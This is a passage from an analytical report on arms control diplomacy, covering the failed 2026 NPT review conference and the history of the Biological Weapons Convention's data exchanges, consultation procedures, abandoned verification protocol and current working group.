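The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the American representative disagreed, saying that the United States had been ready to accept Rev.4 and that Iran had held the other members hostage. Russia also regretted that Viet had not put the draft to the conference. If both governments meant what they said, Iran might have had to block the text by itself. But they risked nothing by saying so once the draft could no longer be adopted, and Elbahtimy observes that delegations spend much of the last day trying to avoid blame. Diplomats had also told Flatoff and Kimball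 that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Elbahtimy adds that by then the cuts had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the document passed.

### Attempts to repair the review process

Members had known for some time that their reviews were not working. The 2022 conference failed to adopt a final document but agreed to set up a working group, open to all members, to recommend ways to strengthen the review process. The group met in Vienna in July 2023 and could not agree on any recommendations.

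In 2025 the chair of the preparatory committee tried again with a draft decision. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group that follows the meetings closely, reports in *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025) that the committee did not adopt it. The committee also sent the 2026 conference no recommendations on substance, though it did settle the dates and elect the president.

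The main idea was to make the five nuclear powers answer questions about their disarmament reports, much as members of the nuclear safety convention question each other about their safety reports. In Rev.3 Viet proposed a session for each of the five at every review conference, and the UN disarmament office would collect questions from other members beforehand. Elbahtimy called this the most concrete part of the draft and noted that the five had been reluctant to accept it. By Rev.4 the commitment covered only the next review cycle. Viet had also dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary", which probably meant one without civil society or international organisations.

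On the final evening the United States tried to save this reduced version by asking the conference to adopt the seven paragraphs on the review process (37 to 43) from the failed draft as a separate decision. Japan agreed. Russia rejected the proposal, and China called it a "selective approach" to a text that members had negotiated as a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which Viet made the request himself and Iran joined Russia and China in refusing.

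China's argument reflects the usual reluctance to settle one part of the bargain before the rest. Russia and China would also have had to answer questions about their own arsenals, although so would the United States.

A more modest reform failed on the same day. The Netherlands, several other EU members, Argentina, Australia and Canada wanted to hold the next review in 2030, after two preparatory meetings instead of three. Rauf, who helped to draft the existing rules, opposed the plan because it would have left less time to hold the nuclear powers to account. Any change to the review process needs consensus, which the reviews often fail to reach, so members kept the usual schedule, with preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030 and a review in 2031.

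### What a failed review costs

Viet had warned before the conference that the NPT might lose its credibility if another conference failed, and on 22 May he called the result "disastrous for this regime". He sounded calmer eleven days later, when he told a meeting that it was "disappointing, but it was not surprising". The meeting is described in the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

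Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters that the treaty's legal obligations remain whatever happens at a review. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, said after the 2022 failure that a consensus document is not the only measure of progress. The record of inspections supports both points, since states kept adopting the IAEA's additional protocol after 2010 although no later review agreed a document.

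Elbahtimy dismisses this reassurance as "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty depends on political authority and on members continuing to invest in it, and that three failures in a row show the members no longer agree even on basic principles. Nakamitsu shares some of this concern, since she also urged governments to take the three failures "very seriously".

Elbahtimy's argument is hard to test because lost authority might not show for years. Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that no state has left the treaty since North Korea in 2003. He sees a greater risk that the treaty fades into irrelevance. He also doubts that the 2026 draft would have helped much with the main problems, such as the growth and modernisation of nuclear arsenals. Members did not carry out most of the promises they adopted in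 2000 and 2010, which gives his doubt some support. In disarmament, at least, the failures to agree may be more a result of bad relations between the nuclear powers than a cause of further damage.

Other observers think that members expect the wrong things from reviews. Chatham House argues that a conference working by consensus is almost certain to deadlock when governments want it to take sides in a war. Its model is the 1985 review, when the superpowers set aside their disputes to reach agreement, even though their arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA inspection four years earlier. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, agrees that reviews should not focus on regional issues but accepts that members cannot ignore them.

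Viet largely followed this advice in 2026. He took out the specific references to Ukraine and North Korea, and Russia did not repeat its 2022 objection. The conference failed anyway, because the United States would not give up the sentence on Iran. The cuts also made European governments, Japan and South Korea very unhappy. And a review of the NPT can hardly leave out some of these conflicts, because they raise questions central to the treaty, such as whether a member is hiding nuclear material and whether other states may bomb facilities that the IAEA inspects.

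### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Some non-nuclear states were looking for a way round the deadlock before the 2015 conference failed. Treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but none did the same for nuclear weapons. Austria saw this as a gap in international law, and in December 2014 it pledged to work towards closing it. By the end of the 2015 review, more than a hundred governments had endorsed the pledge, by then called the Humanitarian Pledge because its supporters based their case on what nuclear explosions do to people.

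They took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where they had a majority and the nuclear powers had no veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the possession and use of nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021.

The prohibition treaty has 99 members, more than half as many as the NPT. Its members see it as a way of carrying out the NPT's disarmament clause. The nuclear powers all oppose it, and Rauf reports that none of the five has attended its meetings even as an observer. At the 2026 NPT review, France said it could not accept a paragraph that merely noted the treaty's existence. Rev.4 still contained a brief reference to the treaty.

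By going outside the NPT's consensus process, these states were able to complete a new ban within three years of the 2015 failure. But the ban binds only states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has, so no member yet has an arsenal to eliminate under its provisions. The treaty text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, requires members to designate an international authority to verify that a state has irreversibly eliminated its nuclear weapons programme. A state carrying out its elimination duties must also report on progress to every review conference.

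The first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty opened in New York on 30 November 2026. Governments there wanted progress on verifying disarmament and on helping communities harmed by nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

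## The Biological Weapons Convention from 1986 to 1996: data exchanges and agreed readings of the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. When it took effect in 1975, a government that suspected another member of cheating had two options. Article V allowed it to ask for consultations, though the text set no procedure or deadline for them. Article VI allowed it to complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

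In April 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology laboratory. American officials suspected that the laboratory had released the spores, and they raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, during the first review conference in Geneva. The Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten contaminated meat, which nobody outside the country could check. Eleven years later, the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) recorded, without naming a country, that some members thought compliance "subject to grave doubt" in certain cases and that efforts to settle the matter had failed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

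Between 1986 and 1996, members used review conferences to narrow this gap without amending the treaty. They agreed to exchange data every year, worked out a procedure for consultations, and recorded how they interpreted the ban.

### What the forms ask

The 1986 conference agreed on an annual exchange of information, known as the treaty's confidence-building measures (CBMs), to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The conference left the details to a meeting of scientific and technical experts, who in 1987 drew up forms for three measures, covering laboratories, unusual outbreaks and contacts between scientists. A fourth measure, which had no form, encouraged members to publish their research.

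By 1991, most members were disappointed with how few governments had taken part. The conference that year tried to make reporting easier by adding a cover sheet on which a government could tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". It also asked for much more information.

| Form | Since | What it asked in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | 1987 | Name, location, funding and work of each laboratory with the highest level of containment |
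| A, part 2 | 1991 | Whether the state has a biological defence programme and, if so, its aims, budget, contractors, sites and staff |
| B | 1987 | Yearly figures for infectious diseases, and details of any outbreak that departs from the normal pattern |
| C | 1987 (no form at first) | Policy on publishing biological research |
| D | 1987 | Planned conferences and other chances for scientists to meet |
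| E | 1991 | Whether the state has laws or rules against biological weapons and on trade in dangerous organisms |
| F | 1991 | Any offensive or defensive programmes since 1 January 1946 |
| G | 1991 | Plants that make licensed vaccines for humans |

The second part of Form A is the most demanding. Research on defending people against a germ can look much like research on using it as a weapon, so governments have to describe their defence programmes in enough detail for others to recognise them as defensive. For each site, they must report the floor area of the laboratories, the number of soldiers and civilians who work there, their scientific disciplines, the organisms they study and a list of their publications. Governments also declare vaccine plants, because equipment that grows organisms for vaccines could also grow them for weapons.

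Form B seems almost designed for an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The 1991 conference asked states to send a first report promptly, without waiting for the annual deadline of 15 April, when an outbreak had no obvious cause or occurred near a declared laboratory. But the government that reports the outbreak also fills in the line for "suspected source of disease", so the Soviet Union could have blamed bad meat on the form, as it did in 1979.

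Members have barely changed this system since. They last changed the forms in 2011, when they dropped Form D and trimmed or revised some of the others. Most of the questions are therefore the same as in 1991, although biology has changed enormously.

Governments disagree about what to do next. A longer form would provide more information, but fewer states might complete it. Russia wants members to report on military biological work they do in other countries and on plants that make animal vaccines. It was still pressing for its proposals in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft that members discussed a year earlier proposed more training and a process for considering changes to the system, which would delay any decision on the forms.

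### Who fills them in, and who reads them

In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the treaty's members submitted a report, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, who interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts in 2023 and early 2024. The 1996 review conference acknowledged that not all members had taken part and that some reports were late or incomplete. Like other reviews, it urged members to do better, but these appeals had little effect for two decades.

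Participation has improved in recent years. CBW Events counts 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60 per cent of members. Shearer and colleagues, who leave out duplicates, count 104 for 2023. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 108 returns by 12 September 2025, out of 189 members, and the Unit expected another record that year.

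Daniel Feakes, who heads the small unit that handles the forms, said in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) that the number of members that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Over the same period, the number that met the April deadline rose from 39 to 67. Sixty-three states had reported in all six years.

The number peaked slightly in 2016, which CBW Events links to the attention that year's review conference brought to the subject. It dipped in 2017 and then rose every year. Members did not change the forms in that time, so the rise is more likely due to practical help. Feakes's unit ran 55 training events for officials from 145 member states between 2022 and August 2025, and used voluntary donations to build an online system for submitting reports.

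The national officials who do this work have told the unit that many of them have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries, and that some have too few staff or too little time. In a survey of about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, a third said a report took them more than two weeks. Bhutan told the other members in 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, not a lack of political will.

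Some governments also deny that they have to report. The 1986 conference called the measures politically binding, and members still argue about whether that obliges them to take part. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) describes delegations repeating their old positions on this in August 2025. Several supported ending the argument by making the reports mandatory.

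Nobody has the job of analysing the reports. The support unit collects, distributes and counts them, but has no mandate to compare a state's returns from year to year or to ask about gaps. Each government has to read the others' reports for itself, and few do. In the same survey, 29 per cent of the officials never looked at other countries' reports, another 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent read them regularly. The sample was small and not representative, but these officials were responsible for their own countries' forms, so others probably read the reports even less.

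Outside researchers can't fill the gap, because most members share their reports only with other governments. Only 31 of the 104 reports from 2023 were public. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the CBMs have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Feakes reminded members that the forms were not designed to assess compliance. Still, 77 per cent of the officials surveyed saw value in discussing the reports together. Such discussions would be a modest step towards the questioning that nuclear safety regulators face under their own convention.

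### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first round in 1987, but its returns did not disclose the very large secret weapons programme it was running. CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, traces that programme back to 1928. The forms at the time did not ask about weapons work or even defence programmes, so a government could list a laboratory, describe some legitimate research there and leave out the rest.

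The programme came to light because people who had worked in it talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. Five years of American data returns had evidently not persuaded Alibek that Moscow's story of a secret American programme was untrue. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), by the arms control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, recounts that Alibek realised this after visiting American installations.

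Form F, on past programmes, was new when the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Russia used it in 1992 to declare a past offensive programme. In September of that year, the deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said publicly that banned activities had continued "from 1946 until March 1992", when Yeltsin ended them by decree (The Independent, *Russia broke germ weapons ban*). Form F also starts at 1946, so governments did not have to declare anything earlier.

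That month, Russia issued a joint statement with Britain and the United States, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. Russia said that it had ended offensive research, closed its testing facility, halved its military biology staff and cut funding by 30 per cent. It listed the new declaration among the steps it had taken to resolve British and American concerns. The US government later judged the declaration incomplete and misleading in places.

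Form F therefore did some good, because it gave a new government that wanted to admit to the programme an agreed place to do so. It would have done much less under the old government, which had hidden it and could have ticked "no".

### Reading the ban to cover new science

Article I bans biological agents and toxins according to their purpose. A member may keep small amounts of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but may not keep agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article has no list of forbidden organisms that could go out of date, but it was written before genetic engineering, and members worried that someone might claim a new technique fell outside it.

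In 1991 some delegations wanted to expand the treaty's scope or define its terms more precisely, while others thought the text already covered every relevant development. The conference recorded the second view as the agreed reading, stating that Article I applies to all developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered, whatever their origin or method of production". This statement addressed some states' fears of a loophole without requiring members to negotiate new definitions.

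At the next review, the BWC Review Conference's *Final Declaration* (1996) added molecular biology and "any applications resulting from genome studies" to the fields covered. It also extended the agreed reading of the ban to components of biological agents, so nobody could argue that a dangerous virus fragment was legal because it was not a whole organism. Both conferences stated that releasing pathogens in open-air experiments is inconsistent with Article I unless it has a peaceful justification.

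These additional understandings have lasted well because they are general. In August 2026, the chair of the treaty's working group, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, pointed members to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. The words "artificially created" already cover such a virus, so members would not need a new text to ban its use as a weapon.

But a broad reading does not help decide difficult cases. Article I mentions development and production but not research. Two governments can both accept that the ban covers genetic engineering and still disagree about whether a particular experiment is defensive. The understandings do not specify who should judge, and they do not help members find out about the experiment. Meyer worried about a gap between what the technology can do and members' collective ability to understand it and prevent its misuse.

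### Reading the ban to cover use

Article I also does not mention the use of biological weapons, although it prohibits members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring them. Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 had banned use, but the negotiators removed that ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of these weapons in war, but several states had joined it with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. At the 1991 review, some delegations called the missing ban on use a serious shortcoming.

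In 1996, Iran proposed amending the treaty to insert the word "use" into Article I and the title. Iraq had attacked Iranian soldiers and civilians with chemical weapons in the 1980s, so Iran had reason to care about an explicit ban on use.

An amendment had drawbacks even for governments that agreed with its aim. It would bind only the members that accepted it, so the explicit ban on use would cover only some members for years, perhaps permanently. Proposing to add the word "use" could also imply that the treaty had allowed use until then.

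The conference invited members to send in their views on Iran's amendment and meanwhile settled the point by interpreting the existing treaty. It declared that any use of biological agents or toxins that is inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The reasoning is that a state cannot use a weapon without first having it, and the treaty bans having it "in any circumstances". The declaration repeated this in several places, including the section on national laws. Members have never adopted the amendment.

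The word "effectively" is there because the treaty's text does not mention use. A stricter lawyer might therefore prefer the amendment. In practice, the understanding gave Iran most of what the amendment would have, within a two-week conference.

Members had also never agreed on whether the treaty covers insects that eat crops, though nobody doubts that it covers microbes that kill them. The British draft of 1969 had referred to disease caused by "infection or infestation", but the final treaty does not specify how an agent must do its harm. Cuba raised the question of insects within a year.

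### A procedure for asking questions

Members built the consultation procedure over three review conferences. In 1980 they agreed that any state could call for a meeting of experts under Article V, open to all members, to discuss a problem. The 1986 and 1991 conferences added the details. A government sends its request to the treaty's depositaries (Britain, Russia and the United States). The depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements, and the formal meeting must open within 60 days of the request.

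The meeting may suggest ways to clear up a doubtful matter, call in technical experts or start a procedure within the United Nations. Members agreed to cooperate with it and to give a "specific, timely response" to any accusation. The Trench points out that the treaty's text does not mention clarification, so the reviews created a right to ask for it and a duty to answer. If the participants cannot reach consensus, they follow the review conferences' decision rules, which in principle allow a vote.

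Cuba was the first to use the procedure. In December 1996 its officials noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, and linked it to an American anti-drug plane that had crossed the island on 21 October. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and released smoke to mark his position. Cuba rejected this explanation and took the matter to several UN bodies without result. On 30 June 1997 it asked for a consultative meeting.

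Some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects, but they agreed to hear the complaint without settling that question. The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August, within the 60-day limit, and Ian Soutar of Britain chaired it. Cuba and the United States presented their cases on the first day. Cuba asked for a way to investigate the incident, the United States objected, and the meeting took no action on the request.

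The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997) makes no finding about what happened. Some members thought there had not been enough time to resolve everything. Others thought that simply holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. Members could send in comments, with advice from their own experts, until late September, and twelve did.

Soutar told reporters that the plane and the infestation were both real but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them, according to a news report that FAS reproduces. In December he informed all members that no definitive conclusion had been possible, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. He added that the case showed why members needed the inspection protocol they were then negotiating.

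Soutar was probably right. Nobody from the meeting visited Cuba or tested the insects, although genetic analysis might have shown where they came from. The meeting was allowed to ask for specialist help but did not. The Trench nonetheless credits the procedure with managing the conflict, since Cuba and the United States more or less agreed to disagree and dropped the matter. Outsiders could learn little from the meeting because, as Think Global Health notes, it published only a procedural report.

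The procedure then went unused for twenty-five years. On 29 June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, Russia asked for a meeting about Ukrainian laboratories that had received American funding, alleging that they were doing work the treaty bans. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes the request as an escalation of a disinformation campaign that Russia had run for about a decade. The UN's disarmament office had already told the Security Council several times that it knew of nothing to support the charges.

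Russia's complaint was a much harder case than Cuba's. Russia was at war with one of the two states it accused, and the other was a fellow depositary with a veto in the Security Council. Cuba's complaint had concerned one flight and one insect, while Russia's covered a whole research programme and its details kept changing.

The data exchange helped somewhat here. The United States had listed the disputed projects in its CBM returns, and many of the papers that Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years. Other governments could therefore compare the accusations with what the two states had reported before the war. But this openness did not stop Russia from making the accusation. Georgia had gone further in 2018 by inviting other members to visit a laboratory in Tbilisi that was also a target of Russian accusations. Russia refused to come because such visits have no formal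 status under the treaty.

The consultative meeting closed on 9 September 2022. Its members reached no consensus on the outcome, according to the report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022). Eight states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed Ukraine and the United States, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. The meeting did not vote on the matter, so the report does not show which side most members believed.

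Russia then made a request to the Security Council under Article VI, which Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls unprecedented. It proposed a commission to investigate and report to the review conference due to open in Geneva that November. Only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal on 2 November (Arms Control Association, *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*, 2022). Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Norway's deputy ambassador, Heimerback (2022), in *SC*, said her government had studied the Russian documents and found mostly assertions and interpretations. She explained that Norway abstained because it did not want to set a bad precedent for members that might bring a complaint under Article VI in good faith.

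## The Biological Weapons Convention since 1991: a failed inspection protocol, a small office and a working group

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send when Cuba made its complaint in 1997 or when Russia made its own in 2022. Members had begun trying to create an inspection system in 1991, when that year's review conference ordered a technical study. Over the next ten years the study grew into a draft of a second treaty, with declarations, inspections and an organisation to run them, but the project collapsed in July 2001. Members have since made only small additions to the convention, and from 2023 to 2026 they argued over a package of somewhat larger ones.

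### From a technical study to a draft treaty

In 1991 governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on biological weapons, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a dangerous quantity of anthrax fits in an ordinary building. The review conference therefore set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, rather than opening negotiations. The group was to examine possible verification measures from a purely scientific and technical point of view.

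VEREX, chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and drew up a list of 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, could be used from a distance, while others, such as inspections, interviews with staff and sampling, needed access to a site. The experts considered how much each measure could reveal, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, how much it would cost, and whether it would expose companies' trade secrets. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but combinations, such as declarations together with inspections, could make members more confident in one another.

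A majority of members then called a special conference, which met in September 1994. According to a paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994), delegations generally thought the VEREX report was a good basis for further work, although it left open questions such as which agents and quantities a future system should cover. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

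Progress was slow at first. A draft before the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) in March 1997 would have required each member to submit an initial declaration within 60 days of the protocol taking effect. But the number 60, the organisation that would receive the declarations and the word "verification" were all in square brackets, which marked text not yet agreed. After two years of talks, delegations had not settled whether there would be an organisation.

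In March 2001, with the Fifth Review Conference due at the end of the year, Tóth put forward a "composite text" of about 200 pages that replaced the brackets with his own compromises. Under it, members would declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-containment laboratories and some kinds of production plant. International staff would visit randomly chosen declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate. If one member accused another of cheating, an executive council could send investigators to a suspicious site or outbreak. A new organisation, similar to the one in The Hague that inspects chemical plants, would run the system.

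When the Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July 2001, dozens of governments said they were ready to finish the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. On 25 July the American representative, Donald Mahley, told them the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The group worked by consensus, so this ended the negotiation. It closed its session in August without agreeing on even a report of its proceedings.

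### Whether the protocol would have worked

Mahley objected mainly that the protocol would not help anyone detect cheating. A cheating government could leave a site off its declaration or clean it up before inspectors arrived, and a visit that found nothing might give false reassurance. Honest states would meanwhile expose defence and commercial secrets to foreign inspectors. The United States had more of both than anyone else, and its drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. American officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls, because several developing countries wanted it to limit suppliers' right to refuse sales.

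European governments, the protocol's strongest supporters, accepted that it would not catch every cheat but argued that it would make cheating riskier and more expensive. A state would have to maintain a consistent cover story when experts visited or build a separate secret site, and it could no longer count on an ally on the Security Council to block an investigation.

Both sides could cite Iraq. UN inspectors there had much wider powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit, in 1995, that it had produced biological agents for weapons. This suggests occasional visits would have found little. But the inspectors forced the admission largely by showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Declarations and visits would have let inspectors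 make similar comparisons in other countries.

The American case was therefore fairly strong on detection, but weaker as a case for having no protocol at all. The Soviet Union could leave its weapons programme out of its annual data returns without risking a visit, and nobody from the 1997 consultative meeting went to Cuba to look at the insects. The protocol would have provided for visits in both situations. Critics of the decision also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for narrow declarations and few visits, and so had helped produce the weak text that the United States then rejected.

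Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, puts much of the blame on the consensus rule. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), he argues that the Ad Hoc Group could otherwise have continued without the United States, as several delegations wanted. He is right about the procedure, but a protocol binds only the states that ratify it, and this one would have left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry and a very large defence programme. Its supporters could have taken the text to another forum, as non-nuclear states later did with their ban on nuclear weapons, but they did not.

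### A review suspended for a year

The Fifth Review Conference opened in November 2001, about two months after someone began mailing anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. Most delegations hoped at least to preserve the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. On the last afternoon, 7 December, the United States surprised even its allies by proposing to end the mandate and hold annual meetings instead. Members had no chance of agreeing in the remaining hours, so they suspended the conference for a year to avoid declaring it a failure.

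When members came back in November 2002, Tóth, who also presided over this conference, offered them a short text and made clear that he would not reopen it. Members would meet every year from 2003 to 2005 to discuss five subjects, including criminal laws against biological weapons, the security of dangerous organisms and codes of conduct for scientists. The meetings could promote "common understanding" but could not make substantive decisions. Members accepted the text but adopted no review of how the treaty had worked since 1996.

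The conference also left the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in place, and nobody has formally ended it since. The group has not met since 2001, but some governments still value the mandate because it is the only one the convention has for negotiating a binding instrument. When members created a different working group in 2022, they said that the new body did not "supersede, supplant or change" the old mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

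### An office with three posts

In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference made the next addition, an Implementation Support Unit with a staff of three, which was small enough for everyone to accept. The unit sits in the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, but the convention's members pay for it.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's original tasks, which it describes in a 2025 paper, were to organise meetings, help members carry out the treaty at home, encourage other states to join and handle the annual data exchange. Later reviews added a database in which governments can ask for or offer technical help, and the job of supporting whatever else the reviews decide. The unit may not inspect anything or judge whether a member is complying.

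In 2022 the treaty's members increased the office's staff to four. Five of its officers, including its chief, Daniel Feakes, served at the annual meeting in December 2025, so donations presumably pay for at least one of them.

By comparison, the OPCW, which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, has about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million a year. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million. The biological convention has 189 members but a smaller staff than many embassies. For most of the unit's life, it has cost its members between one and two million dollars a year, including conference rooms and interpreters. The larger organisations' budgets are higher partly because both run inspections, which are expensive, and the IAEA does much other work.

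The unit would close without a renewed mandate, which review conferences granted in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The 2016 renewal is the most significant, because that conference agreed on little else. Any government could have closed the unit by withholding consensus, but none seems to have thought it worthwhile to close such a cheap and harmless office. Lack of money has been a more immediate danger. Several members were late in paying their contributions during the 2010s, and in 2018 the others had to set up a reserve fund to keep the meetings and the unit going.

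### Three more reviews

The Seventh Review Conference in 2011 shortened the data forms and set up the database for technical help. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) notes that several delegations consider the database underused. The conference also arranged more annual meetings, which again could discuss issues but not make decisions.

At the 2016 review conference, members could not agree on what to do between reviews. They decided only to hold annual meetings, and the first, in December 2017, was to seek progress on a programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on institutional strengthening* (2019). Members adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020 at that meeting. Delegates later cited this as a precedent, because an annual meeting had settled a question that members could not settle at a review conference.

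American policy had changed by the time of the next review. In 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, proposed a working group on ways to strengthen the convention, including measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events reported. The United States was again willing to discuss the subject it had closed off in 2001, though Jenkins did not offer to revive the protocol.

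The Ninth Review Conference opened in November 2022, less than a month after the Security Council voted on Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories, and few observers expected much from it. But it agreed on the working group, and the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, later said this had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

The final text contained less as a result. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reports that many ambitious proposals with support from several regions were still in the draft one day before the conference ended, but were then removed. The plan for regular scientific advice lost detail with each draft the president circulated in the last week, until only two sentences were left. In the first, the conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism for reviewing science. In the second, it gives the rest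 of the work to the new group.

### The working group's seven topics

The working group is open to all members and decides by consensus. The review conference gave it fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025, the convention's fiftieth year in force. It may consider "possible legally-binding measures" and make recommendations, but only a review conference or a special conference can adopt them.

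The working group's mandate lists seven topics. Its draft of October 2025 and CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) show what members were discussing under each.

| Topic | Main proposals in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| International cooperation | Networks for laboratories and for teaching biological security; a new cooperation mechanism |
| Science and technology | Voluntary codes of conduct and forecasting of risks; a new advisory mechanism |
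| Confidence-building and transparency | More help with the data forms, and a review of them every five years |
| Compliance and verification | Another working group, starting after the 2027 review |
| National implementation | Education and awareness-raising inside each country |
| Help for a state that has suffered an attack | A database of offers of assistance, on the same website as the existing one |
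| Organisation and money | A larger support unit, with the number of posts still blank in February 2026 |

Most of these proposals would encourage governments to do things they can already do, but a few would change the convention's machinery. For instance, the support unit would compile factual information about the data returns to help members see overall trends, though this falls far short of judging compliance.

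The two new mechanisms would be the largest change since 1972 to how the convention operates. Bencini calls them a first step towards an institutional framework, which the convention lacks.

**The science mechanism** would have two levels. Governments had long argued over whether scientific advice should come from a small selected panel or from a body open to experts from every member state, and most eventually accepted a combination. An open Review Group would discuss developments in biology. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, serving as individuals rather than as government representatives, would write up the results, and members' regular contributions would pay for it. Temporary groups could take up particular subjects, normally at 60 days' notice. In August 2026 delegations agreed that members would get an annual report and each review conference a five-year compilation.

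Several of the open questions are more political than scientific. Some delegations want the experts to report by consensus, although many of those would accept a report that sets out the differing views. Others worry that such rules will hamper the experts. Members also had trouble working out how to start the system. The chair is supposed to compile the list of committee members before the review conference adopts it, but there is no mechanism, and so no chair, until the conference acts.

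**The cooperation mechanism** comes from the other half of the convention's bargain, Article X, which obliges members to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries say that richer members have neglected this obligation. Their support for the 2022 outcome depended on the cooperation mechanism, and negotiators have since kept the two mechanisms so closely aligned that they reorder paragraphs in one text to match the other.

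Under the plan, a small Steering Group would oversee a trust fund for projects, and an Advisory Group of all members would sit above the Steering Group. India recalled that contributions to the fund were originally to be compulsory and that members made them voluntary to reach consensus. Members still disagreed on who may donate and what donors get in return. In August 2026 only the United States opposed money from outside the membership. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute itself if the European Union, which is not a member, could not. Guthrie would judge the mechanism by whether it attracts new money, since otherwise it would only relabel projects that would have happened anyway. He was struck by how seldom delegates raised this.

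The hardest dispute to settle over Article X is about sanctions and export licences. Iran and others regard a refusal to sell peaceful technology as a breach of the article, while exporting countries insist on judging for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. Delegates argued about this throughout the protocol negotiations in the 1990s. By 21 August 2026 delegates had agreed on one paragraph about transfer restrictions, mainly by repeating language from earlier review conferences.

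### What compliance should cover

Governments agree on little about compliance except the next step. They expect the 2027 review conference to set up a new working group on compliance and verification, again open to all members. Compliance is one of the present group's seven topics, and after four years the group would pass most of that subject to the new one.

Part of the argument is about legal form. The 2022 mandate refers to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase negotiators chose to avoid prejudging the result. Some delegations argue that a verification system will work only if it is binding. Others would combine a binding core with voluntary measures, such as visits between laboratories. In August 2026 the United States, which had rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

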